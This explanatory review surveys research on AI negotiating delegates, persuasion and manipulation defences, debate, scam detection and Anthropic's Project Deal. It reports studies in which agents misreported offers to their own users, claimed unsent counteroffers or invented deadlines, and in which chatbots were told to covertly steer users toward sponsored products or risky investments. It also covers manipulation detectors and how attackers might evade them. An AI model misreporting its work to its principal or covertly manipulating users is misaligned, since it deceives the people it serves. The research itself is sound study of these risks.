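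In groups with both labels, players with the AI label earned an average of £0.73 per round, about 18% less than the £0.88 earned by players with the human label. They were somewhat more likely to be left out of a deal, but most of the gap came from worse terms when they were included. Opponents' first offers gave them about 0.7 points less. The gap did not appear to narrow over ten rounds.

Half the design described the AI as a delegate acting for a person, which might have made people kinder to it. The gap was £0.148 with this description and £0.160 when the AI was described as independent. The data can't rule out a modest difference, but they provide little evidence that people are more generous to an AI because a person will bear the loss.

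The 18% penalty is about as large as the apparent benefit of a delegate in *Choose Your Agent*, where access to one raised a player's earnings by about 16%. The games are too different for an exact comparison, but a player whose delegate has to identify itself as an AI could plausibly lose most of that benefit. The penalty was larger when most of the group had the human label (£0.22 per round) than when most had the AI label (£0.12). It is most relevant when a delegate bargains with a person, such as someone selling their own car. A dealer's AI might not penalize other AIs as people do, and the experiment had no real AI players to test this.

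### Writing instructions for a delegate

In both of these experiments, the researchers decided how the AI would behave, but someone who uses a delegate in a real negotiation usually has to tell it what to do. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra studied how much a delegate's behavior depends on the person instructing it, using a sale much like the one in the car buyer's example.

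The car was a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles. The seller could trade it in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal between them created a surplus of $4,000. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for an agent to buy the car and another for an agent to sell it. They could test their instructions in as many simulated negotiations as they liked before their agents negotiated with other participants' agents. Each participant's bonus was their average surplus from buying and selling, divided by 1,000. Someone whose agents bought at $19,500 and sold at $20,500 would have earned $2.50.

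When Imas and colleagues had people negotiate the same sale directly, the results varied no more than the agents' results did, and possibly less. This may be surprising, because all participants had the same goal and the agents knew nothing about the people they worked for, while people who haggle in person differ in nerve and charm.

Some of the variation in results comes from the language model's randomness. To separate this from the effect of the person who wrote the instructions, Imas and colleagues matched agents with different opponents and found that some people's agents consistently did better than others'. Personal characteristics such as gender and personality explained about 17% of the variation, and the text of the instructions explained about 63%. Some characteristics had the opposite effect from the one they had when people negotiated for themselves, so a person who negotiates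 badly may still be good at instructing an agent.

Imas and colleagues call this skill "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an AI so that it pursues what its user wants. They warn that it could become a new source of inequality. Better models made little difference, which suggests that buying a more capable agent won't make up for poor instructions.

The size of the effect may depend on the stakes. Even someone whose agents won the whole surplus in both roles would have earned a bonus of only $4, so some of the variation probably reflects how much effort people made. A buyer with thousands of dollars at stake might test their instructions more carefully.

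Skill at writing instructions is also easier to share than skill at haggling, because anyone can reuse instructions that work, such as those behind NegoMate, the winner of the negotiation competition. A consumer group could publish good instructions for car buyers, although dealers could read them too. AI could also write the instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where people's instructions made little difference to the results, Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted, and the answers shaped the agent's instructions. An interview like this may help people who wouldn't know what to write.

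Even someone skilled at writing instructions can't foresee every situation. Suppose the car buyer tells a delegate to get the lowest price, and the dealer offers $200 off if the buyer takes out the dealer's expensive loan. The instructions don't mention loans, so the delegate has to guess what the buyer would want, and it might accept the offer. Imas and colleagues call this risk "specification hazard". They compare the instructions to an employment contract, which also has gaps. An employer can partly solve the problem by paying for good results, which gives the employee a reason to fill the gaps sensibly. An AI fills them according to objectives it acquired in training, which its user can't inspect or change by offering a commission.

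### Staying involved during the negotiation

A delegate could reduce specification hazard by asking about the loan before agreeing to anything. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested this kind of consultation in 11,200 simulated negotiations, with another language model playing the user. Only one side's agent had a user to consult. It could ask the user questions at any point and needed the user's consent before closing a deal.

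The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average than the same side without one. Agents without a user had all the same preferences in writing, so the gain didn't come from the user supplying missing facts. About half of the gain remained when the user gave guidance only at the start, and all of it disappeared when the user just sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you". The gain varied a lot by game. It was 35.8% in a simple negotiation over one good, but only 1.4% in a used-car sale.

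In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the user was a capable language model that answered every question, with no timer and no wish to be in control. Involving this user improved the results, which shows what good guidance could add but does not necessarily contradict the idea of a human filter. *Choose Your Agent*, by contrast, shows how people behaved when they were in a hurry.

Pan and colleagues also found that in 14.3% of games, the agent misled or unfairly pressured its own user. For example, one agent reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. Others claimed to have sent counteroffers they hadn't sent, or invented deadlines for the user's approval. Agents with a user also misbehaved toward the other side about twice as often as agents without one. Neither kind of misbehavior was linked to better results.

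The user in these simulations couldn't see the negotiation and had to rely on the agent's account of it. The right to approve a deal then offers limited protection, because the deal the user approves may differ from the one the agent negotiated. A delegate for the car buyer should therefore show the dealer's messages alongside its summary.

### People with help against an AI

Very few experiments have had people bargain against an AI with AI help of their own, the situation that matters most for a buyer facing a more capable AI. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain live with a GPT-based AI, but without help. In *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Deng (2026) registered a trial in which buyers with AI help bargain with human sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods.

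Deng's trial directly tests whether people spoil good advice by editing it. The plan was for 100 buyers to contact the sellers of 2,000 real listings, split evenly into four groups. In the first group, the buyer would get no help, and in the second, the AI would provide only information. In the third and fourth, the AI would also write the messages, which the buyer would have to send unchanged in the third group but could edit in the fourth. If editing makes the advice worse, discounts should be smaller in the fourth group than in the third. The trial also covers both products whose normal prices are easy to look up and products whose prices are not, so it could show when information alone is enough.

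The closest match to the car buyer's situation is a laboratory study of renting an apartment. In *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), 32 people played tenants negotiating with GPT-4, which played a landlord instructed to get as much as it could. Each negotiation covered one, three, five or seven issues, such as which utilities the rent would include, and each issue had seven possible outcomes. Tenants knew what each outcome was worth to them but not what it was worth to the landlord.

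Without help, the tenants did about equally well with one issue or three, but their results fell sharply with five and again with seven. Each added issue gives a person more combinations to keep track of, while a computer can compare them easily. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai then gave the tenants a display that estimated what the landlord would accept, and the tenants' results no longer fell significantly as the number of issues grew. The combined payoff also rose, so the tenants' gain didn't come entirely out of the landlord's share.

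The display is a simpler kind of help than a chatbot. It shows the seven options for each issue in a row and colors the promising ones green, and the tenant decides what to offer. It updates its estimates with Bayes' rule after each offer from the landlord, giving a weight of 0.8 to the option the landlord proposed, 0.4 to the options on either side and 0.1 to the rest. It then multiplies its previous probabilities by these weights and rescales them to add up to 1. The display also makes some adjustments for how consistently the landlord behaves and which options the landlord seems to have ruled out.

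At the start, all seven options are equally likely. If the landlord proposes option 4, the weights add up to 2, so option 4 gets a probability of 0.8/2, or 40%. Options 3 and 5 get 20% each, and the other four get 5% each. If the landlord proposes option 4 again, its probability rises to 64%, while options 3 and 5 fall to 16% each and the others to 1% each.

These results need repeating before anyone relies on them. Every participant did the four negotiations without the display first, so they had already practiced against the same landlord by the time they used it. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because people can't forget what they learn from the display. A second group that did all eight negotiations without it would have shown how much practice alone helps. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the display made conversations shorter or longer, and its main results table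 gives identical statistics for confidence and time pressure, which looks like a copying error.

A more strategic landlord might also exploit the display. The display treats the landlord's proposals as evidence of what it would accept, but a landlord can ask for more than it would settle for. In the simplified calculation, if a landlord repeats a tough demand once, the display assigns 64% confidence to that demand, even if the landlord would have agreed to something much better for the tenant. The adjustment for consistency makes this worse because it gives more weight to a landlord that sticks to its position. The display limits the damage by hiding options that are unacceptable to the tenant. To do better, it would need to account for why the landlord made each offer, including the possibility that the landlord knows about the display.

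## Experiments on AI help against persuasion and fraud

A dealer's AI can also cost the buyer money without haggling, by talking them into a worse car. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a real catalog, after secretly designating a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people who used a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. Among those who used a chatbot told to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, and only 22.3% noticed any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide what it was doing, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and 14.6% noticed a bias.

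In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults chatted briefly with a GPT-5.6 model that argued for a government policy. Among people who got no warning, support for the policy rose by an average of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers picked issues on which an earlier chatbot had been persuasive, so the shift on a typical issue would probably be smaller.

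### Debate

One way to offset this is to have a second AI argue back. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a less informed judge decides which is right. The judge may miss the flaw in a false argument but recognize it once the other debater points it out. If the dealer's AI tells the car buyer that a new timing belt adds $800 to the car's value, the buyer's AI can point out that the service record doesn't list a new belt.

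Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant argues for the right answer about half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. A person who faces a more capable AI without help is in much the same position.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Human judges answered 88% of questions about the text correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But debate is less useful when the judge has the same information as the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which judges with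 the same information weren't consistently more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone. The car buyer's situation is different from both, because the dealer's AI may know things about the car that neither the buyer nor the buyer's AI can look up.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. The 68 judges took part in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, all with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Debate raised the share of correct judgments from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

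The consultancy average hides a big difference between good and bad advice. The detailed results imply that judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, and about 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Both groups had started at just over 60%. If a consultant argues for the truth with probability h, the judge's expected accuracy in percent is therefore about

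37 + 47h

which is higher than the 70% for debate only if h is above about 0.7. A buyer with a reliable advisor would do better to listen to it alone than to watch it argue with the dealer's AI. Debate is more useful to a buyer who can't tell which AI to trust.

Carro and colleagues compared debate and consultancy using a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about half (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group started out much worse, so part of its improvement may be due to chance. The groups finished only about 9 points apart. The percentages imply roughly 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, too few to be confident in a difference of that size.

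Even after a debate, these judges were wrong more than 40% of the time. Combining several people's votes and giving confident votes more weight raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting groups discuss the debate first didn't help. A buyer might therefore benefit from showing both sides' arguments to a few friends and asking each of them separately.

The buyer could also let their own AI judge the arguments, but this worked less reliably. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A weak delegate may judge less accurately after reading a strong counterpart's arguments than without them, even when an equally strong AI argues the other side.

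Debate also relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that truth had a smaller advantage when the persuader was an AI system than when it was a human, and that the AI systems were more persuasive overall. Falsehoods were as persuasive as truths among people who had little confidence in their answers, and a buyer facing a more capable AI will often have little confidence too.

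In both of the newer experiments with human judges, the same model argued both sides. The results show how an AI can help a person when it is as capable as the counterpart's AI, but not what happens when it is weaker.

### Written warnings

A written warning takes much less work than a debate and doesn't need a second AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people in a short notice, before they talked to a chatbot, that people can instruct AI to persuade and that AI may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings of this kind cut the change in political attitudes by about 48% compared with no warning. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no clear difference. The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

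Just labeling a chatbot as AI seems to do nothing. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw an AI label shifted by 13.1 points, about the same as people who saw no label, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Another group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal, and shifted by only 6.3 points. This disclosure depends on the firm behind the chatbot being honest about its instructions. An advisor could give the same warning without the firm's help only if it could work out the chatbot's goal.

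Every chatbot in these political experiments was trying to persuade, so the results don't show how often a warning would make people reject honest advice. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that a good warning should make people more discerning, not just more skeptical.

Warnings have been less effective against flattery and sales talk. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A label warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but didn't reliably make them less sure they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. People may trust the chatbot's judgment less and still enjoy feeling understood.

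In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, the share of people who chose a promoted book fell from 61.2% to 55.5% when they saw "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning, but the drop was not statistically significant. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were on average no worse than the others. People therefore had less reason to resist the promotion than they would if a dealer were steering them toward an overpriced car.

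### Warnings during the conversation

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that, unlike a general notice, tells people which messages to distrust. A cartoon dog beside the chat window barks when a separate AI model detects one of five kinds of manipulation, such as flattery or favoring a brand. The dog names the suspected kind and asks the user to reconsider.

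The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a GPT-4o chatbot, which had instructions to manipulate them at ten points. The 30 people with no protection followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, while the 30 who got warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7%. Half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of the group with warnings.

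The dog's model, Llama 3.3 70B, is not stronger than GPT-4o, so in this experiment a helper didn't need to be more capable than the attacker. The attacker was easy to detect, though, because it followed a fixed schedule and didn't try to hide its manipulation. The dog missed about one of the ten planned manipulations per person and raised about four false alarms over the chatbot's 28 replies, so roughly a third of its warnings were wrong. The main result covers only manipulative recommendations, so it doesn't show how often false alarms led people to reject good ones.

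People who had to write a reply to each warning followed manipulative recommendations 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate with no protection. The dog also didn't make people better at spotting manipulation themselves. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. The dismissable warnings apparently changed people's choices without teaching them much, so a person who stopped using the dog might lose the protection at once.

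The largest reduction came from a trial in which the helper had access to the attacker's plans. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, such as pushing them toward risky investments. Without help, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale. The average was 3.3 points for people whose interface marked manipulative replies and explained the motive behind them.

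The chatbot planned which tactic to use before writing each reply, and the interface drew its warnings from that plan. A real advisor would have only the messages. Smith and colleagues tried using an AI model to identify the tactics from the text, but its labels hardly agreed with those of two human annotators, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49. A better model might do better. Christiano argues that recognizing manipulation takes about as much sophistication as producing it, but that doesn't guarantee that a given advisor will recognize it.

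The trial also doesn't show how much the detailed explanations added. People with the interface saw both the explanations and a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, but no group saw only the notice. Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that a notice alone can remove about half of an AI's influence. Smith and colleagues also didn't include an honest chatbot, so they couldn't measure how often the interface raises false alarms.

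### Scams

Fraud is easier to study than manipulation in one respect, because researchers can usually be certain which messages are scams. People spot scams fairly well without help. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people each sorted 146 emails. They caught 74.7% of the phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones.

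Even a weak helper may reduce those false alarms. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people judge emails alone and with help from Llama 2 7B, a small model that was already old at the time. They wrongly flagged fewer legitimate emails with its help. But each person judged only three emails alone and three with the AI, and most had PhDs. Participants also tended to accept the AI's answer when it sounded confident, whether or not it was correct.

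Scams are harder to detect in long conversations because a scammer may spend weeks building trust before asking for money. In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026) built a detector that keeps a running summary of the conversation and checks more often as its estimate of the danger rises. It classified 97.8% of 278 test conversations correctly, but wrongly flagged 6.6% of the 76 harmless ones, which resembled scams.

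A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms, because most conversations are honest. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 conversations are scams, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 6.6% of the honest ones. It will raise 20 correct alarms and about 65 false ones, so more than three-quarters of its alarms will be wrong. Ordinary chats should trigger fewer false alarms than conversations picked because they resemble scams. Even so, a user who gets several false alarms for each real one will probably start to ignore them all.

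Waiting for more evidence before warning someone about a scam reduces false alarms, but the warning may come too late to save their money. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) tested several AI models on phone scams, and three of them caught every scam during the call. But on synthetic calls, 70% to 77% of most models' live alarms were correct, compared with 95% to 100% when the models analyzed the whole call afterward.

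Fewer trials have tested whether these tools help people make correct decisions. Adnan and colleagues' user studies had no comparison group. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), 98 adults heard a simulated scam call, and those who got AI warnings became more suspicious than the others. But the researchers had told everyone in advance that the call might be fraudulent. Suspicion is also a poor measure of protection, since someone who suspects every caller will also reject genuine calls, such as those from their bank.

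In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, Tan, See and Kok (2025) tested an AI that imitates a scammer and shows the user what a scammer would probably say next. If the other person then says something very similar, the user has reason to worry. In an honest conversation, the prediction will look out of place. This helped people recognize scams, especially fake job offers, while leaving the judgment to them. However, the people most at risk were often the least willing to accept the AI's help, which is a problem for any optional advisor.

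### Finding manipulation techniques in advance

All of these defenses deal with known kinds of manipulation, but a more capable AI might discover new ones. Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, has proposed finding them before they appear outside research. He compares this to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to learn how to defend against it.

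Developers would train an AI to persuade volunteers of both true and false claims. A second AI would compare the conversations and look for techniques that are more common when the claim is false. It would have to describe each technique clearly enough for a person to check whether a given message uses it. Developers could then teach people about the most dangerous techniques and train small, specialized detectors to spot them. They would then train the persuader against people who have the detectors, which would force it to find new techniques. They would repeat the process with each new generation of AI.

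A detector built this way could give its user the probability that a message is deceptive, not just a warning. Suppose one message in ten is deceptive, and a technique is three times as common in deceptive messages as in honest ones. A message that uses the technique then has a 25% chance of being deceptive, which is reason to check its claims, though perhaps not to block it.

Smith and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about which replies were manipulative. Davidson's method partly avoids this problem because the developers would know from the start which claims were false. It works best for factual claims and helps little with the moral and philosophical persuasion that worried Wei Dai. The annotators' disagreement still suggests that the requirement that people be able to check each technique may be hard to meet.

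The evidence for training people is weaker than the evidence for giving them a detector. Two groups in the AI Watchdog experiment learned about the five kinds of manipulation before their conversations and got no warnings during them. They followed about 60% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the unprotected group, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

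Under Davidson's proposal, an AI company could train detectors against its own most capable model and give them to everyone, which could give defenders the parity that an individual buyer lacks. But the research would also produce a list of techniques that work. In a discussion of the proposal, one critic said that criminals, advertisers and autocrats would all want this list, and that it would stay dangerous until everyone had the training or the detectors. Keeping the list secret and releasing only the detectors would help, but an attacker with a copy of a detector could keep rewriting a message until it passed.

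## A trial with real goods and data on who has the better agent

In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a trial in which AI delegates haggled over things that people owned and wanted to sell. The company secretly varied which model each person got, so the results, published in April 2026, show how much a weaker delegate cost its user and whether the user noticed.

### How the trial worked

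Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100, which it paid out afterward as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their delegate to bargain. The answers shaped the delegate's instructions. The delegates then posted items, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language on Slack, a workplace chat program. Nobody could step in, and the delegates never asked for approval.

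Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, with the same people, belongings and instructions. In two, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only the deals from one all-Opus market were carried out, and participants didn't learn which market it was until they had answered a survey. The delegates in that market closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then brought their things to the office and exchanged them.

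The comparison between the models comes from the two mixed markets. The belongings in those markets were real, but nobody carried out the deals, so having the weaker delegate cost no one real money.

### What a weaker delegate cost

In the mixed markets, people closed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Opus also got better prices. Across all four markets, 161 items sold at least twice, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. Sellers got $2.68 more on average when they had Opus, and buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05, which a few expensive items pulled above the $12 median. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

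The table shows what these estimates imply for the price of an item, compared with a deal between two Haiku delegates. It assumes, as Anthropic's calculation does, that the two effects are additive.

| | Seller has Haiku | Seller has Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer has Haiku | no change | +$2.68 |
| Buyer has Opus | −$2.45 | +$0.23 |

If both sides upgrade, the price changes by no more than 25 cents, so the upgrades almost cancel out, as they did in the upgrade game. A buyer who keeps Haiku when the seller upgrades pays $2.68 more.

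In the simulated sales of *The Automated but Risky Game*, a better model helped sellers far more than buyers, but in this trial it helped both about equally. This may be because a used plush dog has no retail price for the haggling to start from, so both sides had room to gain.

The stronger delegates may have won some of their extra deals at the expense of weaker ones. If Opus created a lot of new trade, the real market, which was all Opus, should have had more deals than the others. It had 186 of the 782 deals across all four markets, fewer than the average of 199 in the other three, even though two of those included Haiku delegates. Four markets are too few to settle the question, though.

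Anthropic also warns that the price figures could overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because Opus may have been better at finding promising trades, which would help its user just as much.

### Losses that people didn't notice

People rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Opus's deals averaged 4.05, and Haiku's averaged 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

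Survey participants also saw what they would have bought and sold in each of the four markets and ranked the results. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus market higher and 11 the Haiku market. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. With so few people, only a split of at least 20 to 8 would have been statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a real but modest preference for Opus.

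These participants could compare results from several delegates, an advantage real customers lack. But the results differed in more than price. Someone might sensibly prefer the Haiku market because it got them a book they wanted, even if they paid $2 too much for a lamp, so some participants may have noticed the loss and not cared.

Unnoticed losses are a problem because markets normally rely on customers to punish bad suppliers, as diners do when they switch restaurants after a bad meal. But someone whose delegate pays $24 for an item that a better delegate would have bought for $19 sees only a completed purchase at a price they had said they would accept.

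Experience doesn't help much either. If the prices of similar used goods vary with a standard deviation of $10, a person would have to buy about 130 items with each delegate to detect a difference of $2.45 with reasonable confidence. The maker of the weaker delegate therefore keeps its customers, and the maker of the better one has trouble charging more for it. Both have a reason to compete on things users can see, such as the delegate's manner. For example, one participant asked for and got a delegate that talked like an exasperated cowboy.

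An independent tester can avoid this problem by sending different delegates into the same sale, as Anthropic did. The loyalty tests that Consumer Reports and Stanford plan could include such a test, though a rating helps only people who look it up.

### Models, instructions and dishonest sellers

How people told their delegates to bargain seemed to make little difference. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive tactics. These participants didn't pay less as buyers, and as sellers their items were about as likely to sell as anyone else's. The items they sold went for about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices.

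Imas and colleagues found the opposite. In their experiment, instructions explained most of the variation in results, and better models made little difference. Differences in method may explain the conflict. Imas and colleagues had people write and test the instructions themselves, so people who wrote poor instructions got worse delegates. In Project Deal, everyone went through the same interview with Claude, which probably made differences in that skill matter much less. Anthropic also checked only the effect of aggressive instructions, and other instructions might have mattered more.

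A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their delegates traded the books after chatting with each person for about five minutes. Anthropic then reran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions.

Each delegate and its user ranked the same ten books, as a test of how well the delegate knew the user. Their rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the delegates lacked information about their users, not because they traded badly. A similar gap in Anthropic's first trial led one delegate to buy its user the same model of snowboard he already owned. A stronger model can haggle better, but it can't infer everything that a five-minute briefing leaves out.

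Both trials took place under friendly conditions. The participants were volunteers dealing with colleagues for small stakes, and one told Claude he didn't want coworkers to think of him as a haggler. No company was trying to make money from the participants, and nobody attacked the delegates with prompt injection, which Anthropic mentions as a risk in real markets. All the delegates in Project Deal ran on Anthropic's models, and the company benefits if people conclude they need a stronger model.

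A model's quality may matter more when the seller is dishonest. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, describes 6,156 Christmas shopping trips by nine models. On 37% of the trips, the model fell for a plainly fake deal. Claude Opus was the only model that never did. If every model made the same number of trips, the other eight fell for one about 42% of the time.

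### Availability, quality and quantity

A coin toss decided who got the weaker delegate in Project Deal, but in a real market it will depend on money, skill and where people live. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term as the differences in power and outcomes that arise when people have unequal access to AI agents, or have agents that differ in quality or number.

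Availability covers whether companies offer an agent where a person lives, whether the law allows it, and whether the person can afford it and use it in their own language. To act as an agent, a chatbot also needs software that lets it browse, connect to other services and complete purchases, and only a few companies provide good versions of that software.

An agent's quality, as Sharp and colleagues describe it, includes intelligence, speed, reliability, access to outside tools and data, and disposition, such as how aggressively the agent bargains. These can improve separately, so a free agent might soon reason as well as a paid one but still be unable to look up what other people paid for the same car.

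Quantity is the number of agents a person can run at once. Adding nearly identical agents soon stops helping when they all work on the same problem. But a car buyer could send ten identical agents to ten dealers, and each would bring back a different price. This may help the buyer more than a single better agent would, since *The Automated but Risky Game* found that finding a weak seller was worth more than upgrading the buyer.

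Sharp and colleagues argue that agentic inequality differs from earlier gaps in access to technology because agents compete directly. A dealer's better agent can raise the price a buyer pays, whereas a neighbor's faster internet connection doesn't make anyone else's slower.

### Who uses and pays for AI

Most of the data covers AI in general, not agents that buy or negotiate, and most of it is American. Phoenix Center's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* analyzed a US Census Bureau survey of 7,209 adults and found that AI use rose strongly with education and income and fell with age. Brookings, a think tank, found that 57% of people in a national survey used AI for personal purposes.

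Few people pay for AI themselves. According to Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026), about 3% of the bank's customer households do. PNC, another bank, puts the figure at about 2% of US households, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. Consumer Edge, which analyzes card spending, found that in early 2026 between 2.4% and 3.7% of consumers in each income group below $150,000 paid for AI, compared with about 5% above that. The share had roughly doubled in every group within a year.

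People with high incomes are therefore up to twice as likely to pay, but about 95% of them still don't. The gap between richer and poorer buyers is probably much smaller now than the gap between nearly all buyers and a company that has built its own sales AI. These figures leave out AI that people get through work, which could widen the gap between buyers. In a July 2026 survey by the research group Epoch AI, 469 of 1,103 employed adults had used AI for work in the past week. However, an employer might not want employees to use its AI to negotiate personal purchases, such as a car.

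Richer people also use different products. beSpacific's *Claude users skew towards higher-income households; Meta towards lower-income* quotes Epoch AI's finding that 80% of Americans who had used Claude in the previous week lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year. The share was 37% for Meta AI's users, between 56% and 64% for the other big providers' users, and about half for all adults. Epoch AI relied on self-reports, but it excluded anyone who claimed to use "Clarity AI", a service that doesn't exist.

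*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) draws on configurations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to estimate how much each occupation uses AI agents. It finds that use rises with wages, except in occupations that require the most education. But whether current AI can do an occupation's tasks explains more of the variation in use than wages and education do. Since the data comes from a site for programmers, it may be a poor guide to who would use a shopping agent.

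The gaps between countries are larger. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) finds that the share of people who use AI rises with a country's income per person, though the rise is slower among rich countries. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, the two leading countries. That estimate is based largely on data from Windows computers, with adjustments for people who only have phones.

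The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that Claude use in Singapore is 4.5 times as high as expected from the size of its working-age population. More than half of Claude use in India is for coding, compared with about a third worldwide. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how many people have AI help with a purchase or a dispute.

### What better AI costs

Price alone doesn't explain why so few people pay for AI. Particle.news' *Paid AI Use Edges Into U.S. Households as $20 Plans Gain Traction* reports that standard plans cost about $20 a month and plans for heavy users about $100, while the major services keep free versions. Even $20 is hard to earn back on small purchases. Opus saved buyers $2.45 per purchase in Project Deal, so a buyer would need more than eight purchases a month to cover the fee.

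Paying for a better agent makes more sense for a car. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, upgrading the weakest buyer agent saved about $370 on a $12,000 car, even against a strong seller, and a buyer could subscribe for a month and then cancel. If buyers don't do this, it may be partly because they have never seen how much money a weak agent loses them.

Little is known about how much worse free agents bargain than paid ones. Sharp and colleagues list that gap among the things researchers still need to measure, along with how agent use varies by income. Project Deal gives a rough idea, since it compared a company's smallest model with its best, but free versions don't all use the smallest model. Sharp and colleagues expect a cheap agent to become good enough for many tasks, but in a contest, whether an agent is good enough depends on how capable the other side is.

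Open-weight models cost nothing to download and, by Gwern's estimate, are 6 to 12 months behind the best models. But the user still needs a powerful computer and the skill to turn the model into a working agent, so people who already have money or technical help are best placed to benefit. Using a model through a company's servers avoids these problems, but the company controls the updates and can cut off access.

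Running an agent on the buyer's own phone is the safest way to keep the $12,000 limit from a company that might pass it on. But phones can run only small models, which may be easier for a dealer to trick and beat. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, the small Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget more often than stronger models did.

Cheaper models also won't help people who can't use them well. AEI, a Washington think tank, points out that managing agents takes clear writing, delegation and quality control, skills that are already more common among people with more education and income. But Sharp and colleagues expect technical skill to matter less as people become able to instruct agents in plain language. They cite the rapid growth of ChatGPT in low- and middle-income countries.

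### A baseline agent for everyone

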